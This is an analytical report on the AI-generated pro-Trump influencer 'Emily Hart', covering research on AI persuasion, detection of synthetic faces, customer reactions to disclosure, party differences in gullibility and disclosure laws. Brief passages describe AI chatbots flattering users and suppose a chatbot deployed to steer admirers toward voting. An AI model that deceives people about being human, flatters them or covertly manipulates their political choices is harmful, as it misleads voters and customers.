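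A post is more like a fixed written message than a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the two, also in Britain. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points with one model and 3.6 with another, or 41 and 52 per cent. Those figures imply that the fixed messages moved opinion by about 7 points, which is still a lot. However, the participants had a reason to read an argument about a policy because they were in a study, whereas someone scrolling past a woman in a flag bikini might not read the caption.

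The effects also faded. A month after the conversations with one of the models, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change remained. That is surprisingly durable for a single chat, but little of anything Hart achieved in February would be left by November. An account that posts every day until the election could keep renewing its effect.

These results fit the view that Hart had little effect, but another pair of experiments weakens the argument that her followers didn't matter because they already agreed with her. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems talked to British adults for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition with their own names and email addresses. These people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat in the first experiment,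 and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

The AI systems changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. Campaigns know this difference well and spend heavily on getting their own supporters to vote. They have little to gain from trying to convert men who already back Trump, but much to gain from getting them to vote, especially in a midterm, when many people stay at home.

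Signing a petition is much easier than voting, and the researchers paid people to take part in the study. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way outside a study may be getting people to engage with it at all. Hart was very good at getting people to engage. Strangers wrote to her unprompted, and her paying customers confided in her.

Fanvue's software already answered some of those messages automatically. An operator with political aims could in principle connect a character like Hart to a chatbot instructed to get her admirers to the polls. The experiments suggest that this would work better than posting more reels, but that the chatbot would be better at raising money than at getting votes, because the request is simpler. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' last study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations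 for Save the Children.

No report describes Hart, Foster or the TikTok avatars having political conversations of this kind, and Sam probably had only about a hundred paying customers to talk to. The danger is that such conversations are a plausible next step.

People can also become more resistant to AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings in two experiments with 3,208 people and found that they cut the effect of AI persuasion by about 48 per cent. However, a warning can help only people who see one, and Hart's Instagram followers saw none.

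### The November 2026 midterms

Republicans lost heavily in the midterms, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. This doesn't measure the effect of pro-Trump avatars, because nobody knows what the result would have been without them. The accounts could have won Republicans a few thousand votes without preventing their defeat, or they could have had no effect or put people off.

Coverage of AI in the midterms has mostly been about advertisements. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements. After the Republican losses, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're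 probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not worked. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

This is mildly reassuring about fake influencers, since the advertisements had far more funding. But an advertisement is openly meant to win votes, so viewers can discount it. A nurse who seems to be sharing her own opinions doesn't arouse the same suspicion. Talarico's victory is also hard to interpret, because opponents are most likely to attack a candidate who looks able to win.

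The danger may have been real even if an election passes without disruption. After the 2024 presidential election, which many people had expected AI to disrupt, Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that attention from advocates, governments and researchers had made a difference. TikTok said it was removing the 304 accounts after a newspaper found them, so their influence in November may have been small partly because people were worried about it.

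No published study seems to have measured how AI-generated influencers affected votes in the midterms. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that most earlier research on AI in elections dealt with deceptive deepfakes and voters' trust, and it studies what candidates' campaigns produce. Neither covers anonymous characters like Hart. Researchers have also lost access to large-scale data on what people see on social media, as Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* explains, so they can't easily fill the gap.

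### What would settle it

A good study would first establish how many American voters saw the accounts and how often, which would require records that only the platforms have. Follower and view counts aren't enough, because they also include replays, bots and people who aren't American voters, such as Brazilian officials.

The next step would be to compare people who saw the accounts with similar people who did not. Comparing Hart's followers with everyone else would not show whether she influenced them, since they were keener on Trump before they found her. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and Marshall, 2025) describes an experiment around the 2024 election that avoids this problem. The researchers randomly assigned Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow different kinds of progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months, and planned to measure their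 opinions, trust and voting. Researchers could do the same with openly fictional characters, though deceiving participants about who was real would raise ethical objections during an election.

A platform that discovers a network like the one on TikTok could run a better test. It could hide the accounts from a random half of users a few weeks before removing them for everyone, then check public voting records to see whether turnout differed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in turnout from 50 to 51 per cent, the study would need about 39,000 people in each group, counting only those who would see the accounts if they weren't hidden. Detecting a tenth of that effect would take about 100 times as many people, which only a platform could manage.

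Finding out who runs the accounts would require different records, such as those of logins, shared devices and payments. These could show whether one customer was behind several clusters and whether an account had changed owners. TikTok presumably looked at some of these records before it ruled out an influence operation. If it shared them with independent researchers, the researchers could tell whether the 304 accounts were the work of many people like Sam or of one organisation with a different aim.

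## Whether people can recognise an AI-generated woman, and whether knowing changes what they do

Whether Sam cheated his customers depends partly on whether they could tell that Emily Hart was AI-generated, and whether they would have stopped paying if they had known. Nobody has measured either. These are separate questions, because a customer who believed she was real might not mind finding out, and one who suspected the truth from the first picture might still mind a good deal when someone confirmed it.

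### How people do when asked to spot a fake

One large recent experiment suggests that people are fairly good at recognising AI-generated portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 adults through an online game that ran from August 2025 to January 2026, the month Sam created Hart. Each person saw 20 portraits, half of them real photographs and half AI recreations of real photographs, and labelled each one "real" or "AI". They got an average of 17 right (85 per cent), compared with the 10 expected from guessing.

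Older people did much worse. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same scores, reports 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties, 72 per cent for those in their fifties and 66 per cent for those in their sixties. Sam says the first men to write to Hart were in their sixties and seventies, so the last figure is the most relevant. But it probably understates how well those men would do, because it includes women, and women in their sixties who played on phones scored 16 points lower than men of the same age.

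Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a very different result from a similar game. His 165 players also judged 20 pictures at a time, which showed men and women in ordinary settings. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and recognised only 52 per cent of the AI pictures.

The main reason for the gap is probably how the researchers chose their pictures. Kim and Kim used a standard procedure to make one AI version of each photograph with each of two generators. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured the effect of this kind of selection with generators from 2024. The pictures they picked by hand were harder to recognise than 84 per cent of the unselected pictures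 they later generated from the same prompts.

Sam could also select his pictures, discarding any that looked wrong, and he covered the eyes and hair that his generator kept getting wrong. If *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) is a fair guide, he would have had plenty of usable pictures to choose from, because only 82 of the 320 synthetic faces in that study reliably looked artificial to raters. He also had a newer Google generator than the one Kim and Kim tested. The true figure for Hart's best pictures is therefore likely to be closer to 54 per cent than to 85.

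Hart was easier to recognise as AI-generated than a single well-chosen portrait, partly because her pictures often showed her whole body and her surroundings, which gives a generator more to get wrong. In a study by Kamali and colleagues, participants recognised 77 per cent of full-length AI pictures and 73 per cent of AI portraits. Hart's followers also saw many pictures of her and needed to notice a mistake in only one. The sunglasses and cap reduced that advantage by hiding the same error-prone areas each time.

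AI-generated faces were already fooling people before the current generators. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), untrained people with ordinary face-recognition ability did worse than guessing, spotting only 30 or 31 per cent of the faces made by an earlier type of system, which trains two neural networks against each other. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), about 12,500 players of a Microsoft game in August 2024 were right 62 per cent of the time on pictures from a mix of generators. Players did best on pictures of people.

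### Why a phone feed is harder

Participants in these experiments knew that some of the pictures were fake, and their only task was to find them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) criticises earlier research in general for relying on fixed images and an explicit instruction to judge them. A man scrolling through Instagram has no such instruction. He looks at a post for a second or two, and may spend that time on the caption about deportation or on the woman in a bikini.

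Haste alone seems to have only a modest effect on whether people recognise AI pictures. Pavão's players did little better than chance when they answered quickly, but they chose how long to look. Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random, which is a better test. Their participants recognised 72 per cent of AI pictures after one second and 82 per cent after 20 seconds. The shorter time made a real difference, but people who know what they are looking for can evidently still recognise most AI pictures in one second.

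Not suspecting anything may matter much more. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an AI. A few had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person after all. When the researchers then told participants that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, compared with the 11 expected from guessing.

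The researchers put this down to hindsight, as people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Choosing between two partners is also easier than judging one alone, so the 20 correct answers may exaggerate how much participants had noticed. The experiment was small and involved text, not pictures, but it shows how someone could fail to recognise for weeks that Hart was AI-generated and then, after reading the WIRED article, feel that it had been obvious.

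People also have a practical reason not to be suspicious all the time. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pictures in a man's feed are AI-generated, and he is as accurate as the average participant in Kim and Kim's experiment. He would catch about 42 of the fakes but also suspect about 136 real photographs, so more than three-quarters of his suspicions would be wrong. The same accuracy earned an excellent score in the experiment, where half the pictures were fake.

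Dickson's clues, the bikini on the ice and the outspoken conservative who chose New York, were of a different kind. Kamali and colleagues call oddities like the bikini "sociocultural implausibilities", and their examples include people in bathing suits at a funeral. Only 4 per cent of their participants' comments on why a picture looked AI-generated mentioned such implausibilities, while 61 per cent mentioned problems with anatomy. Such implausibilities were also rare in the pictures, so the low figure doesn't prove that people overlook them. The mismatch between Hart's biography and her opinions isn't visible in any one picture, and none of these experiments tested whether people would notice it.

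Neither clue is conclusive. Real influencers also pose in unsuitable clothes to get attention, so a bikini on a frozen lake is better evidence that someone staged the photograph than that the woman doesn't exist. Dickson gave it more weight because she had already found many AI-generated MAGA women and was looking for others.

A suspicious follower could have asked for help. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* studies a Reddit forum where people examine doubtful pictures together. Commenters can do the same less carefully, as they did under Jessica Foster's pictures. Software is now another option. Kim and colleagues found that the best AI models they tested in June 2026 only matched young adults on the portraits, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93 per cent in July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every fake in its main test but also labelled 23 per cent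 of the real photographs as AI-generated. Both models came too late for Hart's followers, and people only ask for help if they already have doubts.

Some of her customers had doubts and wrote to ask whether she was real. Many of the men probably suspected she wasn't but hadn't tried very hard to find out.

### What an AI label changes

People usually think less of something once they learn that AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which is mainly about suspicion in online book reviews, summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. This suggests that confirming a customer's suspicion can still change his attitude, which matters for the fraud debate. In another experiment, 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them less beautiful and meaningful, when they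 were labelled AI-generated.

The loss of trust seems to depend on the setting. The same review describes research in which people distrusted AI-written material when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI work. Instagram has that mix. Fanvue has both real and invented women, so the effect could appear there too, though perhaps less strongly among customers who expect AI personas.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered people and agreed with them. A basic label saying the chatbot was an AI made no significant difference to how people saw it, possibly because it told them nothing new. Labels that warned about the flattery reduced trust slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but people who saw them felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no label.

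That last result may be the most relevant to Hart, who was also designed to agree with her audience. If her customers were paying to feel understood, telling them she was artificial could have lowered their trust in her without making them feel less understood. The comparison is limited because chatbot users usually know they are talking to a machine, whereas Hart was presented as a nurse in New York.

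Sexual attraction doesn't seem to require complete realism either. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026) asked 649 Czech adults who are attracted to women, 604 of them men, to rate six kinds of nude image. Participants found the AI-generated images less realistic but more attractive than the real photographs. Older participants rated both kinds as more attractive than younger participants did. The study used only five figures of each kind, and the researchers picked the AI-generated ones from several attempts, so it is hardly a general comparison of real and artificial women.

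*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) found a similar preference in non-sexual pictures. Its 54 participants saw greyscale, closely cropped faces and rated the AI ones more attractive, with an average of 4.6 out of 7 against 3.6 for the real ones. The researchers asked only afterwards which faces were AI-generated, and participants got about 65 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

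Neither study compared people who knew that a picture was AI-generated with people who didn't. Zakreski and colleagues do cite research on food in which people generally preferred AI pictures to photographs, but less so when they knew which were which. If the same applies to pictures of women, a label would have made Hart somewhat less appealing, though not necessarily unappealing.

These ratings are all weak evidence of whether people would pay. Earlier research cited in *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry et al., 2026) is slightly more relevant, because it found that disclosing an influencer's virtual status affects people's intention to buy as well as their trust. But people often don't do what they say they will, and buying a product that a virtual model recommends is different from paying for the model's company.

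### Attachment to someone who doesn't exist

Knowing that a person isn't real doesn't prevent attachment. The researchers Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided emotional ties that audiences form with presenters and fictional characters on radio and television. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that people can form such ties with AI systems even when they are fully aware that no human is involved. The main difference from radio and television is that an AI system can answer, which makes the relationship feel mutual.

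Hart's relationship with her Instagram followers was parasocial in the older, one-sided sense, since Sam ignored most of their messages, but on Fanvue she answered the men who wrote to her.

Sung asks on KQED why a man who knew that Hart was artificial wouldn't simply use an AI girlfriend on a chatbot site such as Character.AI. Companion apps such as Replika do sell subscriptions to people who know from the start that they are talking to software, which makes Sam's story more believable. But those customers went looking for an artificial companion, whereas Hart's came from an Instagram account that presented her as a real woman. The share of companion app users who are happy to pay is therefore weak evidence of how many of Hart's customers would have been happy to pay knowing she was artificial.

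Openly artificial personas can also put people off. MediaWell's *Like & Subscribe* (2026) describes the reaction in early 2025 to AI characters Meta had created for Instagram, including a single mother who shared parenting stories and a grandfather who gave advice. Users objected that a company was trying to manufacture the lived experience that makes people relatable. Neither the people who complained publicly nor the men who told Sam they didn't mind were necessarily typical.

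Attachment also makes it harder to interpret what customers did after learning the truth. Suppose a man confides in Hart for two weeks, learns that she is artificial, and stays. He may be staying because of a bond he formed while he thought she was real, so his decision doesn't show that he would have subscribed if he had known on the first day.

### The customers who said they didn't care

Dickson doubts that most customers cared whether Hart was fake, and she told KQED more generally, "I don't think people care if something is real or fake anymore." The experiments on trust count against that broader claim. She could still be right about Hart's customers, but the published evidence is thin. It consists of two or three messages that Sam remembers and his impression that many others felt the same way.

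Even if Sam remembers these messages accurately, they can't show what the rest of his customers thought. If he told 100 subscribers, 90 stayed, and one in 30 of those wrote to say they didn't care, he would get three messages. He would also get three if 80 left in disgust and about one in seven of the remaining 20 wrote to reassure him. Most customers didn't mind in the first case and most did in the second, but Sam couldn't tell which had happened without counting the men who left.

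The wording of the messages weakens the inference further. The men said they already thought Hart was AI-generated, so their messages don't show how a man reacts when he believed she was real and then learns otherwise. Customers in that position have the best claim to have been cheated. Some men may never have learned the truth, and even if they were content, that wouldn't show whether it mattered to them.

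Staying subscribed isn't necessarily strong evidence either. Sam seems to have run the Fanvue page for about a month or less before the Instagram ban, so many customers may not have reached their first monthly renewal by then. A man who had already paid for the month could keep his access without deciding anything new. Tips are better evidence because each one is a new decision to spend money. If Sam could show that several men tipped as generously after his disclosure as before it, that would be stronger evidence about those men than anything they wrote to him.

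### Records and experiments that could give an answer

Fanvue's records could show how many men left after Sam's disclosure, and whether customers tipped again, renewed or asked for a refund. People cancel subscriptions for many reasons, so a fair comparison would match customers who had received his message with customers who had been subscribed for the same number of days but had not received it.

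With about 100 customers, this comparison would detect only a large effect, and could easily miss a smaller but still important number of disappointed men. If 50 customers received the message and 20 per cent of the other 50 cancelled, about 45 per cent of those who received it would have to cancel for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference.

Fanvue could learn more from an experiment across many AI personas. It could show a random half of new visitors its usual label, and the other half a plain statement before payment that the woman doesn't exist and that software or the page's owner may write her messages. If 2 per cent of visitors normally subscribe, about 2,300 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent. Fanvue could then compare refunds and renewals to see whether customers who had read the plain statement were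 more satisfied.

Fanvue's payment records can't show whether a man believed Hart was real when he clicked, so recognition needs a separate test. Researchers could put some of her posts into an imitation Instagram feed and ask older American men to scroll through it on their own phones, without mentioning AI. Afterwards they could ask what the men remembered about her and whether anything had seemed odd, before asking whether she was real. This order would separate the men who had noticed something themselves from those who became suspicious because of the question.

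## Whether Trump supporters are easier to fool than liberals

Sam says Hart succeeded because her audience is stupid. Trump's supporters "fall for it", he told WIRED, while "Democrats know that it's AI slop, so they don't engage as much". ("Slop" is an insult for careless AI-generated content.) Most headlines about Hart repeated his claim about Trump's supporters, and Mediaite also reported the one about Democrats. He was slightly more careful on KQED, where he said that he didn't want to stereotype anyone and that MAGA people might just be less aware of technology.

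Apart from the messages in his inbox, his evidence is that he also made a liberal woman, and she failed.

### The liberal account

Once Hart was doing well, Sam tried the same trick on liberals. The new woman had dyed red hair and a nose ring, and posted selfies with coffee in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. He told KQED that she was "a complete flop" because people could tell she was AI-generated. They either ignored her or called her trash, whereas Hart's admirers asked whether she was single.

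No report gives the liberal woman's name, her follower count or the number of posts. Mediaite calls the effort short-lived, but Hart needed three weeks to reach 1,000 followers. If Sam dropped the liberal woman after, say, ten days, he was comparing her first days with Hart's best week. Sung says Sam was busy with Hart anyway.

He also developed the liberal woman less fully. Dickson found her generic and less "fleshed out" than Hart, who had a job, a home town, a truck, a favourite beer and many opinions. The only detail anyone has reported about the liberal woman is that she had coffee.

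The liberal persona's pictures may also have been worse. Her most distinctive feature was her dyed hair, which a cap like Hart's would have covered. If the student left it visible, liberals could see the same faults that Hart's cap had hidden from conservatives.

Nobody knows who left the comments. A conservative might have enjoyed calling a liberal with a nose ring trash. People also commented under Jessica Foster's pictures that she was AI-generated, but nobody took that as evidence that Trump supporters are hard to fool.

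Even comparing two well-matched accounts would prove little, because most new accounts attract few followers. If one in five succeeded regardless of its politics, a second account would fail four times out of five, and Sam would have drawn the same conclusion each time it failed.

His theory also fits badly with other things he says. Some of the angry liberals who helped spread Hart's posts may have known she was fake, but those who argued with her about abortion probably thought she was a real nurse. And if the customers who wrote back had really guessed the truth already, their payments are better evidence of loyalty than of gullibility.

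### Why so many of these characters are conservative

Dickson's guess about why so many of the known characters support Trump is close to Sam's. She thinks Hart's audience knows less about technology than progressives do and is "therefore more gullible", though she adds that some liberals are easily duped too. We Got This Covered also says that such accounts take advantage of people with weak digital skills, but neither source gives measurements to support its claim.

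Age is a simpler explanation. Older people are worse at recognising AI-generated portraits, so a character who attracts retired men will fool more of her audience than one who attracts thirty-year-olds, however they vote. Sam's comparison doesn't separate age from party, because his liberal character, a woman with a nose ring in Bushwick, was unlikely to appeal to retired Democrats, and he never tried one designed for them.

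Valerie Wirtschafter's explanation is that young conservative women stand out because they are rare, which doesn't depend on anyone being gullible. The example she gave WIRED was the uproar over "Swifties for Trump". DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) describes fake images that Trump posted in August 2024 of young women in T-shirts with that slogan and of Taylor Swift endorsing him. The images could attract attention whether or not people believed them.

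Sam's liberal woman would also have stood out less, because Instagram is full of real young women drinking coffee in Brooklyn. A Texas rancher who wanted gun control might have done better. An X user quoted by ThePrint jokingly suggested an "androgynous, trans anime character that loves communism". The underlying complaint, that Sam had picked the wrong character for liberals, is reasonable.

Dickson's other explanation is that MAGA has a stronger visual style. The Star describes the avatar that Trump reposted as having a "high-glam look popular among his fans." Liberals have no obvious equivalent of the red cap that people would recognize as quickly.

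Some evidence from X suggests that Trump supporters are easier to fool than liberals. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used software to find AI-generated text and images in posts about the presidential election from July to September 2024, then examined the accounts that spread each kind most successfully. Of 128 leading spreaders of AI images, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. For AI text, the split between right and left was almost even, at 77 to 74.

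The imbalance seems to have something to do with pictures, because the text should have leaned right too if conservatives had simply been more active on X. But the study measured who spread AI images, not who believed them, and someone can share a flattering picture of a candidate knowing that it isn't a photograph.

Tipping might explain why Sam preferred Americans to Indians, but not why Sam preferred conservatives, since American liberals tip too. Gemini claimed that older conservative men have more money and are more loyal. That would explain why they paid, but neither explanation implies that they are easier to fool than liberals.

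Finally, people copy whatever already sells. Sam did, and the repeated captions that Hsu found on TikTok suggest that others do too. The formula is also older than good image generators. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts* describes accounts that in 2024 used European influencers' photographs with Trump slogans edited onto the women's clothes. These accounts were among 56 profiles that appeared to belong to a coordinated campaign. Whoever ran a campaign like that presumably chose Trump's side because they wanted him to win, so it isn't evidence of which voters are more gullible.

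*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a newer business in which "ghost creators" reach millions of people with nearly identical, sensationalised videos attacking Democrats. AI helps with the writing, but the performers are paid actors, so the videos can succeed without anyone mistaking a generated face for a real one. The number of conservative accounts is a poor guide to how well each one does, because a single early success can inspire hundreds of imitations.

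### What research finds about party and age

A man might believe in Hart because he can't see the faults in her pictures, because he believes most of what he sees, or because she agrees with him. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* draws much the same distinction for false information in general, and calls the three tendencies truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and myside bias. Sam's claim concerns the first two, but myside bias could be just as strong among liberals.

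The best evidence on party differences comes from studies of news headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true or false. Participants answered correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones, and slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

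Republicans being older doesn't explain this gap. The researchers analysed party, age, gender, education and analytical thinking together, which separates their effects. Older people did better than younger ones and were more inclined to call a headline false.

The party gap in ability to tell true from false was 0.42, on a scale where the average person scored 1.19. Very roughly, that is five to seven percentage points in accuracy. This supports Sam's claim to some extent, but with a gap that size, many Republicans still do better than many Democrats. In a separate analysis, the website researchers used to recruit participants made a larger difference than party did.

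Sultan and colleagues also found that people on both sides were more likely to believe headlines that matched their politics, with no clear difference between the parties. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the same pattern, with conservatives and liberals each rating misinformation as more accurate when it comes from their own side's sources. Liberals would therefore probably give a well-made liberal character some of the same benefit of the doubt that conservatives gave Hart.

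The gap on headlines may partly reflect what people usually read. Sultan and colleagues cite research showing that misinformation tends to favour conservative positions and that Republicans see more articles from unreliable sites. A Republican could do badly on a headline test for that reason without being any worse at examining a photograph. The analysis also left out independents, and the older people who volunteer for online experiments are probably better with technology than most people their age.

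A similar gap appears in Italy. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested a representative sample of 3,025 Italians on real and fake news. People with right-wing, populist or conspiracist views were more susceptible to misinformation. This supports Sam's general idea, but the study also concerns news rather than influencers.

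Kim and colleagues found that older participants were less able than younger ones to tell AI-generated faces from real ones, the opposite of the age pattern with headlines. Older people being more trusting doesn't explain this, because no age group leaned towards answering "real".

Accuracy fell faster with age on phones, where most people use Instagram. Kim and Kim found that it dropped by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. Over 40 years, that is a drop of about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer.

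Their results only weakly support Dickson's idea about technology. People who came across AI more often were more accurate, but by the study's estimates this accounted for only about 5 per cent of the decline in accuracy with age on phones. Confidence in spotting AI accounted for about 17 per cent. Attitudes towards AI were not reliably linked to accuracy, so people who despise AI slop aren't necessarily better at recognising it.

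Neither portrait paper reports its participants' politics, and none of the studies described here compares Republicans and Democrats of the same age on AI-generated people. People in their twenties and people in their sixties differed by about 22 points in portrait accuracy, at least three times the rough party gap on headlines. The tasks are different, so this is only suggestive. But if Hart's audience was mostly old and the liberal woman's mostly young, age alone could explain much of the difference Sam thought he saw.

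### Fakes aimed at liberals

Before Sam, a fake-news publisher also said that liberals don't fall for fabricated content. KQED's *NPR Reporter Tracked Down a Fake-News Creator; Here's What She Learned* includes a 2016 interview with Jestin Coler, whose websites published invented stories for Trump supporters. One story, about the death of an FBI agent, got 1.6 million views in ten days. Coler said his team had tried similar things on liberals and "it never takes off", because somebody debunks the story within the first two comments.

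His account is stronger evidence than Sam's because he managed about 25 websites, not all of them fake, and had 20 to 25 contributors. But he gave no figures for the liberal stories. He was also a registered Democrat who said he had started the business to embarrass the far right, so his team may have had more practice writing for conservative readers.

Coler later took a different view. After Trump took office, he wrote in *A Former Fake News Creator on Covering Fake News* that both sides are susceptible and that liberals had become "a prime target" for anything negative about the president. If he was right that losing power makes people more receptive, early 2026 should have been a good time to launch a liberal character, which makes the failure of Sam's account slightly more surprising. However, the account may have failed because the character was poorly made.

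The best-known fake liberal was Erica Marsh, a self-described "proud Democrat" who joined Twitter in September 2022. The Independent's *‘Rage-baiting’ leftist Twitter account is probably fake, expert says* reports that she gained more than 130,000 followers, nearly nine times the highest figure Sam gives for Hart. Her most popular tweet, from June 2023, claimed that no Black person could succeed in a merit-based system. Rosales and Timm-Garcia's *How a real Trump supporter unknowingly became the face* reports that it got over 27 million views. The woman in Marsh's photographs was a real person who supported Trump, and CNN (2023) covered her complaint that August.

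Marsh is weak evidence that liberals are easy to fool. Her posts read like parody, and The Daily Beast's *Viral Leftist Twitter User Likely Doesn’t Exist* quotes the view that her story "makes liberals look like idiots". She most visibly fooled conservatives, who held her up as an example of liberal extremism. Some of her followers were probably liberals who agreed with her, but none of these reports includes a count.

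Still, conservatives were ready to believe that a Democrat would say what Marsh said, just as liberals were ready to argue with Hart. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, Americans are more likely to believe false stories that criticise the party they oppose. People may therefore look less carefully at a fake persona when it claims to be on the other side.

A more recent fake seems more likely to appeal to Trump's critics than to his supporters. *Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax of Trump Kissing Young Woman Goes Viral* (Austin, 2026) reported in September that an AI-generated image of the president kissing an aide had 5.5 million views. A blurry copy was more convincing than the original because it hid mistakes such as an extra finger. The headline blames a Democrat, but it is unclear who made the image, and the view count doesn't show how many viewers were liberals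 or how many believed it.

### A fair version of Sam's test

A fair test would need many characters, and their makers would have to finish each one before knowing her politics. They would choose her face, age, job and home town, and generate all her pictures with a plain cap and sunglasses. A coin toss would then decide whether she got conservative or liberal captions, with a matching slogan on her cap. That way, nobody could work harder on the side they expected to win. Supporters of each party could write the captions for their own side, and a separate panel could check that both sets were equally funny and provocative.

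Some of the characters should also be familiar liberal or conservative types, and others should be surprising, like the rancher who wants gun control. If the surprising women did better on both sides, that would support Wirtschafter's explanation.

Researchers could show these posts, mixed with posts from real influencers and from apolitical AI-generated women, to equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats in every age group. Participants would scroll through them without a warning about AI, choose whom to follow, and only afterwards say which women they thought were real. If Republicans were worse than Democrats of the same age at telling real from fake, even with the apolitical women, that would support Sam's claim. If each party did worse on its own side's women, the cause would be political sympathy. If both parties did worse on the conservative women, the cause would more likely be the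 visual style. Republicans might also recognise the fakes as often as Democrats but follow them anyway, which would fit what Sam says about his own customers.

The study would need about 1,400 people from each party to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 70 and 65 per cent accuracy if each person judged one picture, and fewer people if each judged several.

To find out which accounts grow faster, researchers would need a live trial in which every character posted on the same schedule for the same number of weeks. If 20 per cent of conservative accounts and 10 per cent of liberal ones reached 10,000 followers, they would need about 200 accounts on each side to detect the difference. If the true figures were 50 and 10 per cent, about 20 on each side would give them the same chance of detecting it. Researchers would have to label every account as AI-generated, because unlabelled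 accounts would deceive the public and break Instagram's rules. They could then learn which politics attracts more followers, but not which audience is easier to fool.

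## Whether disclosure rules would have stopped it

The conservative podcast host Emily Austin told Fox News that there "needs to be at least transparency" about AI personas, and Vissamsetti wants stronger and more consistent disclosure rules. But Meta already had a rule on labelling realistic AI video, and Sam ignored it. A law would have helped only if it had deterred him more than Meta's rule did, or had required a company to add the label itself.

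Only one of the four most relevant laws took effect in the months when Hart was on Instagram, and it overlapped with her account for at most nine days.

| Law | Start | Who has to act | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2026 amendment to its IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Platforms and AI services | The IT ministry and the courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI companies and people who use AI professionally | Mainly national regulators |
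| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026; 1 January 2027 for large platforms | AI companies, then platforms | The state attorney general and local government lawyers |
| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | People who make advertisements | The state, through civil penalties |

### India

India's rules fit Sam's Instagram posts best. They cover realistic AI-made pictures, video and audio that viewers are likely to mistake for a real person or event, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on an Indian government portal. The person shown doesn't have to exist, so Hart would count. The rules apply even though the posts were free, because Instagram's duty begins when a user uploads something.

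Before publishing a post, a large platform must ask the user whether the post is AI-generated, check the answer by technical means, and add a prominent label if it is. *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, suggests the question could be a yes-or-no one. Sam would have had an obvious reason to answer "no", so the label would have depended on Instagram's check. The rules exempt plain text, so the captions would not have needed a label even if Gemini had written all of them.

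A platform that misses a false answer hasn't necessarily broken the rules. It must take reasonable and proportionate steps, and it fails in its duty if it knowingly lets unlabelled AI content through. The law firm points out that the rules don't define "knowingly". A platform that fails in this duty can lose safe harbour, its legal protection from liability for what users post. That is a serious threat to Meta in general, but it matters only when someone takes legal action over a particular post.

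The rules might have worried Sam more than they worried Meta. They also prohibit some AI content, including sexually explicit material, so a label would not have made his Fanvue pictures acceptable. A platform can suspend a user who shares prohibited content and, where the law requires it, reveal that person's identity to the victim. Sam has told two journalists that being named could end his career, so he may have feared exposure more than any fine, if he had known of the rule and thought anyone would use it.

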